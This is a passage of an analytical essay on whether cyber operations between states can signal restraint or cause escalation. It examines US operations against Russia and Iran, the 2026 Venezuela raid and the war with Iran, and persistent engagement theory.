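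This is good evidence that governments tolerate cyber attacks but not that they recognize limits in them, because engineers had looked for a limit in NotPetya's code and found none. The victims' governments may have held back because most of the damage fell on companies, or because they did not want to confront a nuclear power. A small effect does not necessarily show restraint either. The attack on Poland's larger heat plant did little harm because security software stopped it.

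The first premise also applies to only some cyber operations. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence* recounts a 2022 proposal by the analysts Dmitri Alperovitch and Samuel Charap that the United States answer a major Russian cyber attack on the West with a "shock-and-awe demonstration", which could include disrupting the internet throughout Russia. They hoped this would prevent an escalation that might end in nuclear war. Russia's leaders might not have seen a nationwide internet disruption as restrained merely because no bombs fell.

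An attacker can show restraint more convincingly if it can reverse what it has done. According to pbvinge's notes on *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, the Lonergans suggest that an attacker could reassure its target by revealing operational details, such as a kill switch that stops the code. This would be better than a promise because the target could test the switch and then end the attack itself. However, the switch would stop only the code that the attacker had disclosed.

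### Secrets that both governments keep

The second premise has precedents from before computer networks. Carson argues in *Secret Wars* that powerful states often hide their part in foreign wars to keep those wars limited. Other major powers almost always find out, but they often keep the secret too. A review in Lawfare describes how the United States detected Soviet pilots fighting in the Korean War and said nothing until it declassified the intelligence half a century later. Because both governments kept quiet, neither had to explain to its public why it was not at war with the other, and each could infer that the other wanted to contain the fighting.

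Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, puts cyber operations in the same tradition. He argues that most of what rivals do in cyberspace is a contest between intelligence services, with five elements:

- collecting more and better information than the rival
- exploiting that information for advantage
- covertly undermining the rival's morale, institutions and alliances
- disabling its capabilities through sabotage
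- putting assets in place to gather intelligence if a conflict comes

States may tolerate one another's covert campaigns as a safer substitute for war. Rovner therefore thinks cyber operations might help leaders who feel pressure to act in a crisis but are wary of using force. In Chesney, Smeets and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, he adds that Cold War intelligence services developed unspoken rules against some targets, such as family members, and some methods, such as kidnapping.

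Rovner's theory explains why a target might tolerate an intrusion, but not how it would learn what the intruder intends. He writes that success in an intelligence contest means keeping the other side uninformed, which is hard to reconcile with sending it a message. In the same roundtable, Michael Warner, a historian at the NSA and US Cyber Command, points out that secrecy kept traditional espionage small, whereas cyber operations can reach millions of people and threaten assets that a government cannot do without. The restraint that spies learned to expect of each other may not carry over to operations of that size.

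Carson's argument is also harder to apply to cyber operations because it depends on the rival government knowing about the operation and the public not knowing. A cyber operation can easily produce the opposite result. Iran did not recognize Stuxnet as an attack while it was working, and private security companies then described it publicly, so Washington and Tehran had no chance to keep it between themselves.

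An attacker can supply the missing knowledge by admitting responsibility in private. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, distinguish two kinds of secrecy. In a clandestine operation, the attacker hides the preparation and the attack itself, which is practically necessary because a forewarned target could fix the weakness. In a covert operation, the attacker hides its responsibility, a political choice it can make after the attack. It can deny involvement, claim credit publicly, or identify itself through a signature or message that only the target will see.

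Poznansky and Perkoski, who were mainly interested in coercion, argue that private avowal lets a target give in without embarrassment and with less pressure to retaliate. An attacker could also use private avowal to reassure the target's leaders, by telling them that it had chosen the operation over an air strike and considered the matter closed. The leaders would know that an attack had happened and who was responsible, but they would have only the attacker's word that the attack was over.

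Nobody knows how often attackers privately acknowledge an operation to the victim. Poznansky and Perkoski point out that outsiders cannot tell whether a victim does not know who attacked it or is pretending not to know. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence against private avowal. But supporters of the theory cannot count every quiet case as a success either, because in some of them the attacker may have sent no message.

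### Was force a real alternative?

The third premise holds only if the attacker could have used force and the target knows it. If France is right that an Iranian unit sabotaged refrigerators in 700 French shops, France learned almost nothing from the absence of missiles, because Iran could hardly have bombed the shops. A cyber attack may be the most harmful thing a weak state can do to a distant and stronger one. The United States has many ways to hurt Iran more violently, so its choice of a cyber attack is better evidence of restraint.

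Even then, the target rarely sees the attacker's deliberations. A leader can reveal them, as President Donald Trump did in June 2019 when he announced that he had called off air strikes on Iran. The target still has to judge whether the attacker has rejected force or only postponed it.

In early 2024, the United States made a choice that was harder for Iran to interpret. After Iranian-backed militants killed three American service members in a drone attack, anonymous officials told NBC News that the US response would include cyber operations. In her Irregular Warfare Initiative article, Lonergan calls this probably the first known case of the United States warning of a cyber attack in advance. The United States then bombed Iranian and allied targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and officials told the *New York Times* that it had also carried out cyber operations against Iranian targets.

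The warning made it more likely that Iran would notice the attack and know who was behind it. But Washington plainly had not used cyber operations in place of force. Iran could infer at most that Washington had used them instead of bombing Iran itself. Officials gave no details, so the public does not know what the operations did or whether Iran noticed them.

The target must also see the operation as a substitute for force, not as preparation for it. Disabling an air-defense radar for an hour kills nobody and does no lasting damage, but an air force would want the same thing just before a raid. An attacker can therefore show restraint by sparing civilians and still alarm the target by interfering with its ability to fight. Lonergan suggests that the 2024 operation could have disrupted Iranian military systems, and she contrasts this with an attack on civilian infrastructure, which would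 set a precedent that Washington would not want others to follow. Yet the Lonergans also warn that attacks on systems that conventional and nuclear forces depend on are the most likely way for cyber operations to cause escalation.

### Why a crisis can reverse the message

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, accept much of the case for restraint. They think the Lonergans' earlier work and Rovner's help explain why no state had answered a cyber attack with armed force. But they object that all this experience comes from the relatively peaceful decades since the Cold War. They describe four mechanisms through which cyber operations can calm a conflict or worsen it, depending on the circumstances.

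They call the calming mechanism "pressure release". When there is no major crisis, or when both sides strongly want to limit a conflict, leaders can use cyber operations instead of force, and tension falls. For example, the *New York Times* reported that Iran's supreme leader had blocked any large, direct retaliation against the United States but allowed cyber activity.

In a "spark," by contrast, cyber conflict itself causes a crisis. Healey and Jervis expect this to become more likely as countries depend more on their networks and attack each other's networks more aggressively. They note that the US military's first cyber command had about two dozen staff in 1998, while Cyber Command had 6,200 people in its operational forces alone by 2018. These figures measure governments' effort rather than the harm they do, but Healey and Jervis also point to increasingly serious attacks over the same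 period.

In the mechanism they call "pull out the big guns", the crisis starts over something else, such as a territorial dispute. Governments then take risks in cyberspace that they would have avoided in calmer times. They use attacks that might fail or spread, and worry less about losing access for spying. Their targets become less willing to treat an attack as a harmless way to release tension.

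The last mechanism, "escalation inversion", is the most damaging to the theory of accommodative signaling. When war seems likely, each side has reason to launch its cyber attacks first. Surprise makes them more effective, and an attacker that waits may lose its access if the target fixes a weakness. Jim Miller, formerly the Pentagon's third-ranking official, called the incentives to open a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "enormous". An attack made for these reasons could start a war even if the attacker was only preparing for one.

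Healey and Jervis add that a belief in restraint could make this worse. In surveys, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyber attack than for a bombing that did the same damage. Healey and Jervis worry that an adversary could take this finding, which optimists consider comforting, as permission to try an attack it would otherwise have avoided. If leaders assume that cyber attacks release pressure, they may launch more and larger ones until that assumption proves wrong.

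Bayes's rule, with invented numbers, shows how the same act can change its meaning. Suppose that in calm times a state with limited aims would choose a cyber attack over force eight times in ten, and a state seeking war would do so only twice in ten. A target that began undecided would become 80 percent confident that the attacker's aims were limited. In an acute crisis, however, a state that has decided on war might open with a cyber attack nine times in ten. The target's confidence in limited aims would then be

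(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 47 percent.

That is slightly lower than before the attack, although the attack is identical. A target in such a crisis would probably also start out more suspicious. If it gave limited aims a 30 percent chance before the attack, it would end at about 28 percent.

A private explanation would be most useful at this point, but it might not arrive in time. Healey and Jervis wrote in 2020 that the cyber hotline between the White House and the Kremlin was suited to political messages but not to a fast-moving crisis. They recommended generous funding for new hotlines and for back channels run by former officials and officers.

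The two sides of this debate partly agree. The Lonergans accept that cyber operations may contribute to escalation once a war has begun, and they urge governments to communicate their intentions clearly. Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations can calm a dispute when both parties want to limit it. The two sides disagree mainly about acute crises short of war, where the Lonergans expect accommodative signals to be useful. The US–Iranian crisis of 2019 cannot settle this disagreement, because both theories predict a mild outcome when neither government wants war.

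The attack on Viasat's satellite network shows more clearly the risk of reading a cyber attack as a substitute for force, because Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine about an hour later. Russia had already prepared the invasion, so the cyber attack did not cause it and is not an example of escalation inversion. The attack does show that a state can open a war with a cyber attack whose effects are modest and repairable. With Russian troops massed on its border, Ukraine had little reason to take such an attack as a sign of restraint.

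## What happened when the United States tried to send measured cyber signals to Russia and Iran?

Between 2016 and 2019, the United States warned Russia and Iran several times, sometimes in words and sometimes through cyber operations. It wanted both countries to take the warnings seriously but did not want to start a wider conflict. Most public knowledge of the operations comes from anonymous American officials, who sometimes disagreed about what the operations were for.

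### The 2016 warnings to Moscow

In 2016, Russian intelligence officers stole emails from the Democratic Party and arranged their publication before the US presidential election. The Obama administration feared that retaliating before the vote would provoke something worse, such as tampering with voting systems, so it relied on warnings. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* counts at least five. President Obama warned Vladimir Putin in person at a summit in China in September. According to Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, he deliberately left the consequences vague. In October, Rice gave the Russian ambassador a written note from Obama that threatened more economic harm than Russia had ever seen.

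On October 31, the administration sent a further message over a link between the two countries' nuclear risk reduction centers. According to Lawfare, the link dates from 1987 and is meant to prevent misunderstandings that could escalate to nuclear war, and the two governments extended it to cyber incidents in 2013. It is separate from the line the White House and the Kremlin use in a crisis, though The Independent and others reported that Obama had used the "red phone".

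Rice saw the channel as an answer to Russia's complaint that Washington was not using official channels, and did not consider it escalatory. The message expressed concern about hacking from Russia but did not directly accuse the Russian government. According to NBC News, it also said that the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace. *Obama threatened war over alleged Russian election hacking* (2016), published by the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet, describes this statement as a threat of war. It can also be read as a routine statement of the American legal position.

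Moscow certainly noticed the warnings and knew who had sent them, so they passed the first two tests more easily than any covert intrusion could. But Washington had not yet acted, and it meant the warnings to make Putin worry about what it might do, not to convey a limit. Russia denied interfering, both in public and in private. The only thing Rice found notable in Putin's reply to the written note was a reminder that Russia was still a nuclear power. Over the hotline, Russia said it had suffered some of the same hacking.

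Obama later said that the United States saw no further tampering after his September warning, as DW's *Obama warned Putin over US elections* (2016) reports. But the Senate committee found that Russian military hackers looked for weaknesses in county websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida as late as October, and sent more than 100 malicious emails to Florida election officials and organizations days before the vote. Rice and her deputy, Avril Haines, thought the warnings had still kept Russia from doing more, such as altering votes. That is possible, but only if Russia had considered altering votes and dropped the idea because of the warnings. The committee concluded only that the warnings "may or may not have tempered Moscow's activity".

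After the election, Obama expelled Russian officials, imposed sanctions and said that some of his other measures would stay secret. Officials later said one of these was planting code in sensitive Russian systems where Russia was bound to find it. The code would do no significant damage, serving only as a reminder of American reach. A 2019 New York Times article, reprinted in the NZ Herald, similarly says that Obama ordered a "message-sending action" inside Russia's power grid, and that it was unclear whether this accomplished much.

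Nobody has said publicly whether Russia found the code. If it did, the code's harmlessness would have been a poor guide to American plans, because Obama had also authorized a separate program to place implants that could do real damage if the conflict worsened.

### Messages to Russian operatives in 2018

By the 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command had a more aggressive doctrine and more freedom to act without the president's approval. In October it began contacting individual Russians. Some were military intelligence hackers, and others worked for the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company whose employees posed as Americans on social media. *U.S. Begins First Cyberoperation Against Russia Aimed at Protecting Elections* (Barnes, 2018) describes the effort as the first known overseas cyber operation to protect American elections.

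The United States used emails, texts and pop-up windows to tell these Russians that it knew their real names and that they should not interfere in other countries' affairs, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Los Angeles Times (2019). Barnes told Texas Standard that some outside experts wanted Cyber Command to destroy the Russians' computers instead, but that the command feared provoking a stronger response.

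The messages passed the first two tests. Two people told the Post that managers at the Internet Research Agency were so disturbed that they began searching for employees who might have leaked the names. This evidence is unusually good because it describes what the target did in private. It shows that the agency took the messages seriously, but not that it believed the Americans would do nothing more.

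On Election Day, November 6, and for about a day afterward, Cyber Command cut off the agency's internet access. Officials told the Post they wanted to stop the agency from casting doubt on the results during the vote count, to show that interference had consequences, and to "inject a little friction". One defense official said the operation was "not escalatory" because it only pushed back in the same way Russia had for years. Another official doubted that it would persuade "the decision-maker at the top".

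The two sides described the damage differently. American officials spoke of a blocked connection. According to cybersecurity researcher Olejnik's blog, Russia's Federal News Agency, an outlet linked to the Internet Research Agency, said that attackers had destroyed a disk controller and disabled two of four hard drives in its office on the evening of November 5. The outlet said they had also erased servers in Sweden and Estonia. Global Voices reports that the outlet nevertheless called the attack a "complete failure". It also cites BBC Russian's sources inside the Internet Research Agency, who said the attack wiped the servers of its US department.

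If the Russian accounts are right, the attack was more destructive than the Americans acknowledged, and Moscow had reason to distrust their description of it. But the news agency may have exaggerated. Either way, the operation did poorly on the third test, because the public accounts disagree about what it broke. As for the second test, the news agency traced the attack to servers belonging to American companies, including Amazon, but noted that hackers often use such servers to hide their location. The earlier messages and the timing were probably better clues to its source.

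When the Post reported the operation the following February, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the many cyber attacks from US territory showed why Russia needed a "sovereign Internet". A bill to increase state control of Russia's internet was already before parliament, and its explanatory note cited the aggressive US cyber strategy. Global Voices found no proven link between the bill and the attack. The bill's supporters had a reason to present the attack as part of a larger threat, whatever they privately believed.

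In Axios' *Reading Cyber Command's message to Russia* (2019), Buchanan said that Russia was unlikely to misinterpret this kind of signal, although governments have no shared understanding of what cyber actions mean. Moscow probably did understand the demand to stop interfering. But Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, told Axios that the message was a warning that the United States could and would take such actions again. A target that understood this warning would have expected more attacks.

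### The report about Russia's power grid

On June 15, 2019, the New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's power grid. American spies had been studying the grid's control systems since at least 2012, but officials said the new effort was far more aggressive. Some called it a signal to Russia, while others said it put the United States in a position to strike if Putin became more aggressive. The same code could serve both purposes, but the second description was unlikely to reassure Russia.

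It is unclear who, if anyone, authorized the disclosure. The Times described the article to the government before publication, and National Security Council officials said they had no national security concerns about it, though that does not show they planned the disclosure. The columnist Bershidsky (2019) inferred that officials wanted Russia to read the article, mainly to tell the Kremlin about the new approval procedure, since Russia already knew that Americans were in the grid. Four days before the article, John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, had said publicly that the United States was widening its range of targets to tell Russia and others, "You will pay a price."

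Trump then called the article "a virtual act of Treason" and said it was untrue (Choi, 2019, *Donald Trump slams NYT report on US cyberattacks against Russia*). Two administration officials had told the Times they believed nobody had briefed him in detail on the operation. Others said they were reluctant to do so because he might cancel it or mention it to foreign officials.

The law did not require officials to brief the president on the intrusions into Russia's grid. *U.S. Cyber Command and the Russian Grid* (Chesney, 2019) explains that a 2018 statute allowed Cyber Command to respond to sustained cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. A classified directive reportedly still required the president's involvement when an operation would cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. Chesney, a law professor, infers that the government probably applied this rule to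 using code against a grid but not to planting it, though the intrusions may also have been narrower than the news article implied. If he is right, Washington treated planting the code as routine, although Moscow could easily see it as preparation for war.

The Kremlin noticed the confusion. In TASS's *US cyberwar against Russia is hypothetical possibility, says Kremlin spokesman*, Peskov said a cyber war against Russia might be possible if American agencies were doing this without informing their president. Other Russian officials tried to sound unworried. In Reuters' *Russia Thwarts U.S. Cyber Attacks on Its Infrastructure* (2019), an unnamed security source claimed that Russia had seen and neutralized such attempts. The Energy Ministry said the grid was well protected.

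After the article, Russia knew to look for American code, so the disclosure passed the first test and, despite Trump's denial, probably the second. It failed the third completely because, according to the Times, nobody could know how deep the intrusions went without seeing classified details, and perhaps not until someone activated the code. It also did badly on the fourth, because Russia could hardly rely on a president to keep to a limit on an operation he apparently knew little about.

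### Two operations against Iran

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved an air strike and then called it off because of the Iranians it would have killed. The same day, he approved a cyber attack on a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to target oil tankers, according to *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran* (Nakishima and Sonne, 2019). More than two months later, Iran was still trying to recover data and restart some systems, including military communications networks, officials told the New York Times, as quoted by Israel National News.

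This attack on Iran is the best American example of a cyber attack used as an accommodative signal. Trump had an air strike ready and publicly explained why he had rejected it, so Iran could compare the cyber attack with the strike he had nearly carried out. The cyber attack did lasting damage to something Iran was using against shipping, and no deaths were reported.

Iran very likely noticed that the systems had failed, and news reports within days named the United States as the attacker. But the reports disagreed about the target. Some early ones said that Cyber Command had disabled computers that controlled missile launches, which Iran could have taken as preparation for an air strike. In late August, Lawfare wrote, based on newer reporting, that the operation may have been narrower than previously understood. Iran's engineers could see which of their own machines had failed, but not whether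 the Americans were still inside others. The operation therefore passed the first two tests and partly passed the third. Trump's public remarks provided some evidence on the fourth.

Iran's communications minister, Mohammad Javad Azari Jahromi, said in June that American cyber attacks on the country had not succeeded. His statement, like Iran's statements about Stuxnet, does not show how serious Iran's leaders thought the damage was.

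The second operation followed the September 14 attack on Saudi oil facilities, which the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed on Iran. *U.S. carried out secret cyber strike on Iran* (Ali and Stewart, 2019) cites two officials who said that American forces carried out a cyber operation in late September against Iran's ability to spread "propaganda". One said that the operation had affected physical hardware, but they gave no further details. The article was not published until mid-October.

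Jahromi replied that the Americans must have dreamt it. If he was sincere, the operation failed even the first test until Reuters reported it, though it may have passed the first two if he was bluffing. Either way, it is almost impossible to tell from the words "propaganda" and "hardware" where the attack stopped, and there is no public evidence that Washington explained its limits to Tehran privately.

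### Does revealing access use it up?

Lonergan's point that revealing a cyber capability can make it useless applies to all these signals. Jensen (2019) calls this "use and lose" in *What a U.S. Operation in Russia Shows About the Limits of Coercion*. Jensen adds that China, Iran and North Korea can also learn from the disclosure, because they use much of the same hardware and software as Russia, and doubts that a warning about a midterm election was worth losing access that the United States might need to defend a NATO ally.

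Lin (2019), in *U.S. Cyber Infiltration of the Russian Electric Grid*, drew the opposite lesson from the Times article. He inferred that the United States must have had several ways to attack the grid, because its officials would have been foolish to let the newspaper reveal their only one. He also expected Russian infrastructure to contain many exploitable flaws, as American infrastructure does.

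Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that Russia, once alerted, has an 80 percent chance of finding and closing any particular route into the grid. With a single route, the United States has a 20 percent chance of keeping its access. With five independent routes, its chance of keeping at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

Lin's inference assumes that the officials had considered the disclosure carefully. They may instead have let it pass because the article named no plant, tool or software flaw. Revealing that an intrusion exists sacrifices less than revealing how it works, and using it may sacrifice more than either. The June attack on Iran supports this distinction, because the loss of access and intelligence came mainly from the attack itself. Officials discussed the attack's results partly to answer colleagues who doubted that it had been worth that loss,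 according to The Hill's *US cyberattack took out Iran’s ability to target oil tankers*.

Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* argues that leaks use up a scarce resource, which shows that the United States means what it says. But if Lin is right that there are plenty of ways into a target's networks, a leak gives up little and is weaker evidence of resolve. It also doesn't show restraint, because the more spare routes Russia thinks the Americans have, the less it can be reassured by learning about one.

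### Did the words do the signaling?

In most of these cases, the United States conveyed nearly all of its message in words. The 2016 warnings were themselves words. In 2018, it could use a pop-up window to say who was watching and what they wanted, which it could not do by cutting an internet connection. The code in Russia's grid had no effect that the Russian public could see, and Iran might not have noticed the September operation without the article.

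The operations still made American messages somewhat more credible. An employee of the Internet Research Agency who had ignored an American text in October had better reason to believe the next one after losing internet access in November. The June attack on Iran also did damage, whether or not anyone reported it. But the targets could not tell from either the operations or the messages what the United States would refrain from doing.

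Press leaks are an especially poor way to convey a limit. The target cannot tell whether an anonymous official speaks for the president, and the official may have a different audience in mind. The Iranian government might have searched the August leak for a message to Tehran when the leak's sources were trying to win an argument in Washington. Anonymity also lets the government deny what it has leaked, which Defense One considers an advantage, but the government could just as easily deny a promise to stop.

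A hotline message has a known sender and can state a limit exactly, but it cannot resolve a dispute over what happened. In the 2016 exchange, the United States and Russia sent eight messages, only three of them substantive, and never agreed on whether Russia had done anything. A hotline would be more useful for telling Russia that an American operation was over, because Russia would not first have to admit to anything. No public record shows that the United States used it that way.

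### What the lack of retaliation proves

Neither Russia nor Iran is known to have answered these operations with armed force. As in earlier cases, this does not show that the targets recognized a limit, because they may have missed the operation or been afraid to respond. Four kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- **Internal discussion.** Intercepted messages or later archives could show whether leaders thought that the operation was finished. The NSA had evidence of this kind about Iran's motive for attacking American banks.
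- **A private reply.** The target might acknowledge the limit, or offer one of its own.
- **A specific change in conduct.** The target might stop the activity that the sender objected to soon after the signal, while continuing others.
- **Defensive behavior.** A target that believed the attack was over would have less reason to keep its forces on alert.

There is little public evidence of how Russia interpreted the American signals. The Internet Research Agency searched for leakers, which shows that the message arrived. Putin's mention of nuclear weapons suggests that he took the written warning as a threat, or wanted to make one of his own. Neither reaction shows that Russia recognized any limit to American intentions.

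Iran's conduct after June 2019 also gives little support to the idea that it took the cyber attack as a call to de-escalate. It seized a British-flagged tanker in July, after British forces had detained an Iranian one, and according to Washington and Riyadh, it attacked Saudi oil facilities in September. Iran may have understood the American restraint and concluded that it could safely go further. Even a clear improvement in a target's behavior would be hard to attribute to a signal. Jensen asks how anyone would know that the signal was the reason if Russia did stop interfering in elections.

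### Cyber attacks alongside open force in 2026

In 2026 the United States openly used cyber operations as part of military attacks. On January 3, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump told reporters that the lights in the city had been largely off because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command and Space Command had helped clear a path for the aircraft carrying the raiding force.

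A temporary blackout does less lasting harm than bombing a power station, so choosing a blackout may have spared some civilians. But the United States was trying to remove the country's leader by force, and its choice of method did not limit that aim. Venezuelan officers took the blackout as a sign that worse was about to happen.

The war with Iran began on February 28, when the United States and Israel launched a bombing campaign. Caine said Cyber Command and Space Command were the "first movers" and had disrupted Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. Trump urged Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was finished. Here, too, the cyber operations supported an attack with very wide aims.

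These operations may make it harder for the United States to send a measured signal later. In June 2019, an Iranian officer whose military network failed could interpret the failure in light of Trump's decision to call off an air strike. An officer who sees the same failure now will also remember that American cyber attacks have opened the way for a raid and a war, and may respond before finding out whether aircraft are coming.

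## Can rivals settle limits through repeated contact instead?

Russia and Iran had to judge each American operation mostly on its own, and could not tell from it where the Americans would stop. Some American strategists think it is too much to expect a single operation to show this. They expect rivals to learn each other's limits over thousands of encounters, by seeing what the other side attacks and what it leaves alone.

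### The idea of an agreed competition

The main architects of this theory are Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the Pentagon, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati. They start from the premise that borders keep rival armies apart in peacetime, but networks are connected, so a state has to assume that its rivals may be operating in them at any moment. They call this "constant contact". A rival can use it to accumulate gains, such as years of stolen industrial secrets, without doing anything that would justify a war.

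Some advocates of persistent engagement conclude that deterrence, in which a state threatens to punish an attack, is suited to preventing armed conflict but not to stopping a steady stream of smaller operations. Under persistent engagement, a state instead continuously looks for its rivals' operations and disrupts them.

*What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) argues that this need not cause escalation, because states already compete within limits. It borrows nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's idea of an "agreed battle", in which each side has its own reasons not to escalate and both gradually learn which moves the other regards as within the rules. Kahn did not mean that the two sides fully understood each other or would keep to the limits forever.

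"Agreed competition" covers everything from doing nothing up to, but not including, cyber attacks with effects equivalent to an armed attack. Fischerkeller and Harknett think states have tacitly accepted this upper limit, since they have rarely crossed it, but are still working out what is acceptable below it. They acknowledge that a state may try to make very disruptive attacks seem normal, or may accidentally escalate by misjudging what its rival would accept. A state that keeps losing the competition may also turn to armed force.

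They developed the theory into a book, *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), with Emily Goldman, a strategist at US Cyber Command. A reviewer in War on the Rocks praised the book's analysis of why most cyber conflict stays below the level of war, but considered its policy advice weaker.

### How the theory became American doctrine

The theory quickly became policy, partly because those who developed it were close to policymakers. Goldman led the team that wrote Cyber Command's 2018 vision, according to Chesney and colleagues, and Harknett had been a scholar in residence at the command and advised on its concepts. In the vision, the command adopted persistent engagement and predicted that this approach would "clarify the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable behavior in cyberspace".

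That September, the Defense Department's cyber strategy directed the military to contest adversaries' malicious activity during "day-to-day competition". It also adopted defending forward, or acting outside US networks, close to where an adversary's operations begin. Cutting off the Internet Research Agency that November was an early example. Because the theorists helped shape the doctrine, its adoption is not independent evidence that the theory is right.

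### What tacit bargaining requires

The idea that conduct can settle limits comes from Schelling. *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller, 2018) draws on a 1960 article in which Schelling described understandings that American and Soviet forces had reached without negotiating. American bombers on patrol stayed on one side of certain lines, which the Soviets could presumably recognize and to some extent monitor. Neither side jammed the other's military communications. Schelling thought this required only a shared interest in avoiding a war by mistake, not trust.

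Rivals can settle a limit through repeated contact only if each side can see the other's moves, both can recognize the stopping point, and both have something to lose if the limit fails. Schelling wanted the limit to be simple and all-or-none, like "no gas" in the Second World War.

Fischerkeller found that American policy did nearly the opposite. In a 2015 report to Congress, the White House promised a "nuanced and graduated" policy that would stay ambiguous about thresholds. Its sanctions rules used terms such as "significant disruption", which gave a rival no definite point at which to stop. Fischerkeller suggested clearer limits, such as a ban on botnets (networks of hijacked computers), on any operation against the global financial system, or on all operations against nuclear command networks, including spying. But a government can't observe that a rival isn't spying on it, so a state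 that kept to this last limit would have trouble showing that it had.

An article in War on the Rocks that supports persistent engagement argues that most cyber operations are better described as faits accomplis, in which a state takes what it wants before its rival can respond, than as signals. If so, rivals would have to infer each other's limits largely from acts that nobody intended as messages.

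### Testing one limit

Suppose rivals were trying to establish a rule that no state may kill people by attacking civilian infrastructure. This should be one of the easier limits to settle, because it is close to the upper limit that Fischerkeller and Harknett think states already accept.

A rival would probably notice an attack that killed many people, but it can't see a decision not to carry one out. Volt Typhoon's access to American water and power companies would look the same whether China had ruled out lethal attacks or was saving them for a war. It could also be unclear whether a state had broken a limit. Newsweek reports that a German hospital temporarily stopped emergency admissions in November 2026 after an extortion attack on its computers. If a patient had died on the way to another hospital, officials would have had to decide whether the attack was the cause and whether a state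 was behind it.

Slow attribution makes it even harder for rivals to settle limits through repeated contact. *Creating Restraint in Cyberspace* (Atkins, 2021) notes that a rival learns more from a response that comes soon after the offense. France took four weeks to publicly blame Iran for the refrigerator attacks, and a response that late is harder to connect to what provoked it.

A limit of "no deaths" has the simplicity that Schelling wanted in a stopping point, because it differs in kind from "few deaths". However, attackers often can't control whether anyone dies. The French freezer fires, for example, could have killed anyone in the shops. If the limit depends on the result, an attacker may keep or break it by luck. If it depends on the attacker's intention, the target can't see whether the attacker kept it. A ban on all attacks against civilian infrastructure would be easier to recognize,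 but states have already attacked such infrastructure many times.

Most rivals both have power grids and water systems to protect. Atkins writes that in 2020 Iran attacked an Israeli regional water system, and Israel soon afterward disrupted a major Iranian port. By choosing another civilian target, Israel made it clearer what it was responding to. Atkins thought the two countries might eventually decide to leave some civilian infrastructure alone.

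That had not happened by 2026, when the Iranian unit that France blames for the freezer attacks claimed similar attacks in Israel. But Israel and the United States had gone to war with Iran that February, so Iran had less reason to preserve any earlier understanding.

Attacks on civilian infrastructure have caused blackouts, spoiled food and fires far more often than deaths. Attackers may be observing a limit on killing, but luck and good defenses could also explain this record. Atkins counts "malware designed to kill" among the signs that cyber operations are becoming more dangerous, citing a program called Triton. Casualty counts don't include failed attempts to kill, so they can make attackers look more restrained than they are.

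### What thousands of encounters can teach

Repetition has a real advantage over a single signal, which some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that its rival has ruled out lethal attacks and that the rival would make one operation in every hundred lethal. After 300 operations with no lethal attack, the second possibility looks much less likely:

chance of 300 nonlethal operations without a limit = 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent

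confidence that the rival has a limit = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95 percent

No single small attack could reassure the government that much. But if a rival without a limit would save its lethal attacks for a war, it would also carry out 300 nonlethal operations in peacetime, and the government's confidence would stay at 50 percent. Rivals can therefore learn a good deal about each other's ordinary conduct from repeated contact, but almost nothing about what they would do in a crisis, when Healey and Jervis expect the incentives to change.

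### Why contact might make conflict worse

Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, doubt that rivals will learn restraint even in ordinary times. They compare a stable rivalry to a thermostat, which reverses changes in temperature. Persistent engagement would work this way if Russian hackers who lost their servers to an American operation then scaled back their hacking. Healey and Snyder expect the hackers to retaliate instead, so that each response adds to the conflict.

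The nearest model of stable rivalry is tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It did best in political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1980 experiment, which used a repeated game where both players gain more from cooperation than from mutual hostility. Atkins recounts Axelrod's example from the First World War, when British and German units that faced each other for long periods first stopped attacking each other at mealtimes and then extended the truce.

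Those soldiers could see when the other side fired. In cyberspace, a government may mistake spying for an attack and retaliate. Its rival, which thinks it has done nothing wrong, then retaliates too. If both sides answer every attack, one mistake can keep the exchange going until one of them lets an attack pass.

Governments may not agree on which acts count as moves. US intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he blamed Washington for the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, and for the Olympic doping scandal. Healey and Snyder add that different parts of one government can undermine each other's messages. The US military might hold back a retaliatory attack because it considers a Chinese intrusion acceptable espionage. But if the Treasury imposed sanctions over the same intrusion and another military unit broke into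 Chinese infrastructure to prepare for war, China would be unlikely to notice the restraint.

They also object that persistent engagement has not produced the stability its supporters promised. After eight years, they see no obvious fall in hostile activity, and Cyber Command's reports to Congress list dozens of operations but no rival that has backed down. Healey asked in 2018 how long success would take and how anyone would recognize failure. Until those questions are answered, supporters can always say the military needs to be a little more aggressive.

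The lack of a visible decline in attacks is a fair criticism of the promise of stability, but it is weaker evidence that the operations achieved nothing. Attacks might have grown faster without them, and some successes may be secret. The number of attacks also doesn't show whether rivals have learned any limits, because they could attack more often while still avoiding the same few targets.

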